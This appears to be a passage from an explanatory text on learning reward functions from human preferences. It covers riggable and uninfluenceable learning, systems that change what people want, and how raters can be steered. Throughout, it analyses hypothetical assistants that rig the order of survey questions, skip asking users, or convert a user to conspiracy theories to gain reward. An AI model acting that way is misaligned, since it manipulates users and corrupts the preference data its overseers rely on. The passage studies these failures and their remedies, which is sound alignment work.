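Such an experiment would show which method better recovers a goal that people already have. It would be weaker evidence about their own tastes, because respondents who have a scoring rule have less reason to let an earlier question shape what they want. Tests on people's own preferences have no known reward to compare with. Experimenters could infer one from what people do or say, but *Human irrationality* warns that wrong assumptions about bias could mislead them.

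## When the learner chooses the order of questions

So far the company has decided which question comes first, by coin toss or by its schedule. An assistant that keeps learning after launch may instead choose what to ask each user next. If it gets more reward when users turn out to prefer a particular reply, it can exploit the order effect by asking questions in the order that favors that reply.

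Suppose the assistant treats each user's choice between the two replies as that user's reward function, then tries to satisfy it. It writes blunt replies well and warm ones badly, so it earns 10 points from a user who chose the blunt reply A and 1 point from a user who chose the warmer reply B. With the survey's percentages, the assistant's average points per user are

candour question first: 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 1 = 6.85
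comparison first: 0.40 × 10 + 0.60 × 1 = 4.60

An assistant that maximises its points will always ask the candour question first. Ordinary optimisation leads it to choose the order that yields more points, even if nobody programmed it to mislead people.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same time. They describe a learning process by the probability it gives each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if these probabilities come entirely from beliefs about the environment μ:

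P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), where the sum runs over all environments μ

The environment, which includes the people in it, then determines which reward function is right, and the agent's actions only help it find out.

A weaker property is unriggability. Before acting, the agent can average the reward functions it might learn, weighting each by its chance of learning it. The process is unriggable if this average is the same whatever policy the agent follows, and riggable otherwise.

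In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The banker reward function yields 10 and the doctor one yields 1, because banking is easier to succeed in. The type of process depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of process |
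|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| The parents answer independently, and either answer is equally likely from each | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

When the parents answer independently, no fact about the world determines the right career. If the mother says banker, the child becomes certain that banker is right, so banker must be right in every world where she says it. In one of those worlds the father says doctor, so by the same reasoning doctor must be right there too.

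In the riggable case, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever reward function is right. Asking the father is now better by 1 under both functions. The child still asks the mother, because asking her yields a reward of 10 − 1 = 9 under the banker function, while asking the father yields 1 under the doctor function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. They also show that, for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would make the agent accept one.

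The assistant's process is riggable too, because the share of users the assistant expects to choose A depends on the order of the questions. The assistant would give up as much as 2.25 points per user to keep control of that order.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse is only partly true. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, and so the same best behaviour, though it may need different reward functions and a larger set of environments. Unriggable processes can still be unsafe. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing, but it can't change which side it plays. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is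 unriggable, but the agent will choose the reversal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

### Fixing the order in advance

The company can remove the assistant's incentive by tossing a fair coin for each user before any answers come in, and making the assistant use the order the coin picks. The expected share of users who choose A is then 52.5%, whichever reply the assistant writes better. The assistant can't raise its average of 5.725 points by changing the order.

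The commitment must also cover when the assistant can toss the coin again and when it stops asking users. If it tosses again, at most once per user, whenever the comparison comes up first, three-quarters of the sessions will open with the candour question and the expected share for A will rise to 58.75%. The stopping rule matters if the company pools the answers. Suppose the assistant stops after one user if that user chooses A, and otherwise asks one more. The expected share for A in its final report is then about 65%, even with a fair coin. A learner that starts with a correct prior and updates by Bayes' theorem avoids this problem, because its average belief after the next answer equals its current belief.

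The assistant may also gain by not asking. Suppose it considers the two reward functions equally likely for a user it hasn't asked. Sending a blunt reply earns an expected 5 points, compared with 4.6 for asking the comparison first. If the assistant can see the coin and skip the survey, it will skip the survey whenever the comparison is due to come first. Armstrong and colleagues found similar behaviour in a small simulation where both parents would have said doctor. The agent avoided them and went for the banker's money, earning 4.9 under its undecided reward function but −0.1 under the doctor function.

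Their remedy is to define the reward by what would have happened under a default policy. They compare three instructions to an agent about a reward function in an envelope. If the agent must maximise what someone wrote there an hour ago, it cannot influence the target. If it must maximise what the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the reward function itself. If it must maximise what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, it can still write in the envelope, but this doesn't change the target. In the simulation, an agent with a target of this kind learned to earn 0.9 by becoming a doctor.

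For the assistant, the default policy could be the coin toss. An answer in either order would then only be evidence about what the user would have said under the toss. Suppose the candour question never moves anyone from A to B. Of the 65% who choose A after it, 40/65 would also have chosen A with the comparison first. The assistant should therefore give such a user a probability of

½ + ½ × 40/65 = 0.81

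of choosing A under the toss. Users who choose B after the candour question would choose B in either order. The average over all users is 0.65 × 0.81, or 52.5% again, so asking everyone about candour first no longer gains anything. But this calculation needs an accurate estimate of the order effect, while an enforced toss does not.

Neither method shows that 52.5% is the true share of people who prefer A. A coin that puts the candour question first one time in five removes the incentive equally well but gives an expected share of 45%. Even under frame monotonicity, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 65%. The coin prevents the assistant from choosing a number in that range, but the company chooses one when it sets the odds, and the company may have its own reasons to prefer blunt replies.

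Even if a coin flip determines the order of the questions, the assistant may still choose which pairs of replies to compare most often. That choice can change the ranking that a Bradley–Terry model learns when no single reward function fits the answers. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A company that wants to be able to correct its survey later may therefore have to give up some protection against manipulation.

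### When the system changes what people want

So far, question order has changed only people's answers. If the candour question changes what they want, choosing the order with a fair coin doesn't settle which version of the person the assistant should satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem by giving a person several possible cognitive states, each with its own reward function. A state includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

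In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes this at first, so the first exposure scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure scores 100. The total over three steps is 100, which is higher than the score for leaving him alone. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

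Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system and find a cost in each.

| What the system maximises | Cost |
|---|---|
| Each moment's reward, as the person judges it then | Rewards turning people into ones who are easier to please |
| The whole history, as the person judges it at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so influence can pay even more easily |
| The whole history, as the person judges it at the start | Can lock in early views or make the later person miserable |
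| Reward as judged by the person they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences further, and can still influence them badly |
| Each moment's reward, but only if preferences develop as they would without the system | Often allows only inaction |
| Only the next step's reward | Allows influence that works at once, and makes the system less capable |
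| Reward under one function that the designer considers correct | Someone must choose the function, and pursuing it can lead the person to reject it |
| A result at least as good as inaction under every reachable reward function, with no further gain possible for one function without a loss for another | Often allows only inaction |

A system that judges everything by a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to influence that person, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. A character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but will dislike being one. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps him one, although his later self scores every step at −10.

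Planning only a short way ahead is also an incomplete remedy. It would protect Bob, because converting him increases reward only from the third step. But clickbait brings reward immediately and its harm appears later, when users lose trust, so a system that looks further ahead has more reason to avoid it. The candour question affects the next answer, so a short horizon would help only if it ended before that answer.

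The last objective in the table doesn't require the company to decide which influence is legitimate, but it does require a definition of inaction, and it favours whichever arrangement the company defines that way. Suppose users want blunt replies after the candour question and warm ones otherwise. If the company treats the comparison-first survey followed by a warm reply as inaction, switching to the candour question and a blunt reply fails the test, because the switch scores lower under the reward function that favours warmth. If the company treats the candour question and a blunt reply as inaction, switching to the comparison-first survey fails instead.

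These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows every reward function and how its actions change them, so more data wouldn't resolve the difficulty. They add that a different story with the same numbers as Bob's can make the influence seem desirable, so the numbers alone may not determine which objective is right.

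### Influencing respondents on purpose

Some researchers deliberately influence people so that their answers fit the learner's model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare short routes in a delivery game. Participants first learned the game's reward function, which subtracted 1 point for each move and added 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching the destination.

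The researchers tried to move people towards one of two models. Under the partial return model, people prefer the route that collects more points. Under the regret model, they prefer the route whose decisions are closer to the best available. For example, buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return but may still have been a bad decision.

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
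|---|---|---|---|
| Display each route's partial return or regret | 39 and 43, with 42 controls | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to apply the model | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach the model in one game, then test in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | None |
| Change the wording of the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Small, not significant |

The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers towards partial return, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no clear effect. In a version with random outcomes and ten people per group, a question meant to encourage a third model, based on expected future points, did not significantly move answers towards that model. It significantly moved them towards regret instead.

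Most interventions also helped the learner recover a reward function that led to near-optimal play. But when people were taught partial return in the original game, their answers fitted the model better and the learned rewards performed worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards under that model. Their tests compare individual answers, and answers from the same person are not independent, so the p-values overstate the strength of the evidence from groups of nine or ten people.

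### Training or steering

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express a reward function without changing the function itself. In the delivery game, they could compare the reward function the learner recovered with the values they had taught people. A company that trains people to choose between blunt and warm replies can't make that comparison. If it asks which reply is more honest about the plan's weaknesses, more people may choose the blunt one, but their answers may no longer reflect which reply they prefer.

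One useful test for steering is whether the person who designs the training gains from a particular answer. A company that tries ten wordings and keeps the one that most favours the answer it wants has steered its respondents, even if each wording sounds reasonable. It can reduce this risk by choosing the wording before it sees any answers, though a wording chosen in good faith can still change what people want.

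Asking respondents whether they approve of the training helps only if they understand its effect and answer both before and after it. Approval afterwards may be a result of the training, as it would be for Bob, so approval at both times is better evidence.

Asking the candour question first could count as either training or steering. A company might have decided in advance to learn what people prefer after thinking about candour, or the assistant might ask that question first because doing so earns 2.25 more points per user. Respondents would give the same answers either way, so no one could tell the two apart from the answers alone.

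### Working conditions

Employers may also influence raters unintentionally. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that stress and repeated exposure to distressing material lead raters to favour replies that validate people's feelings immediately. In the candour survey, such raters would probably favour the warmer reply. Randomising question order would not correct this bias, because strained raters would appear in both groups.

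The paper illustrates how such a bias could remain after averaging. If 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a reply, that reply's overall share of wins rises by 3 points. A reply that would have won 50% of comparisons would win 53%, which raises its reward by about 0.12. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

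These numbers are assumptions. The paper offers a hypothesis and a framework for an audit but doesn't measure any effect on preference labels, and most of its evidence about strain comes from content moderation. The audit would send a model 200 prompts, some about distress and some neutral, and measure how quickly and how often its replies validate the user's feelings. Even a clear pattern could have other causes, such as a developer's decision to make the model warmer. To attribute it to working conditions, researchers would need records of individual raters over time or an experiment that varied those conditions.
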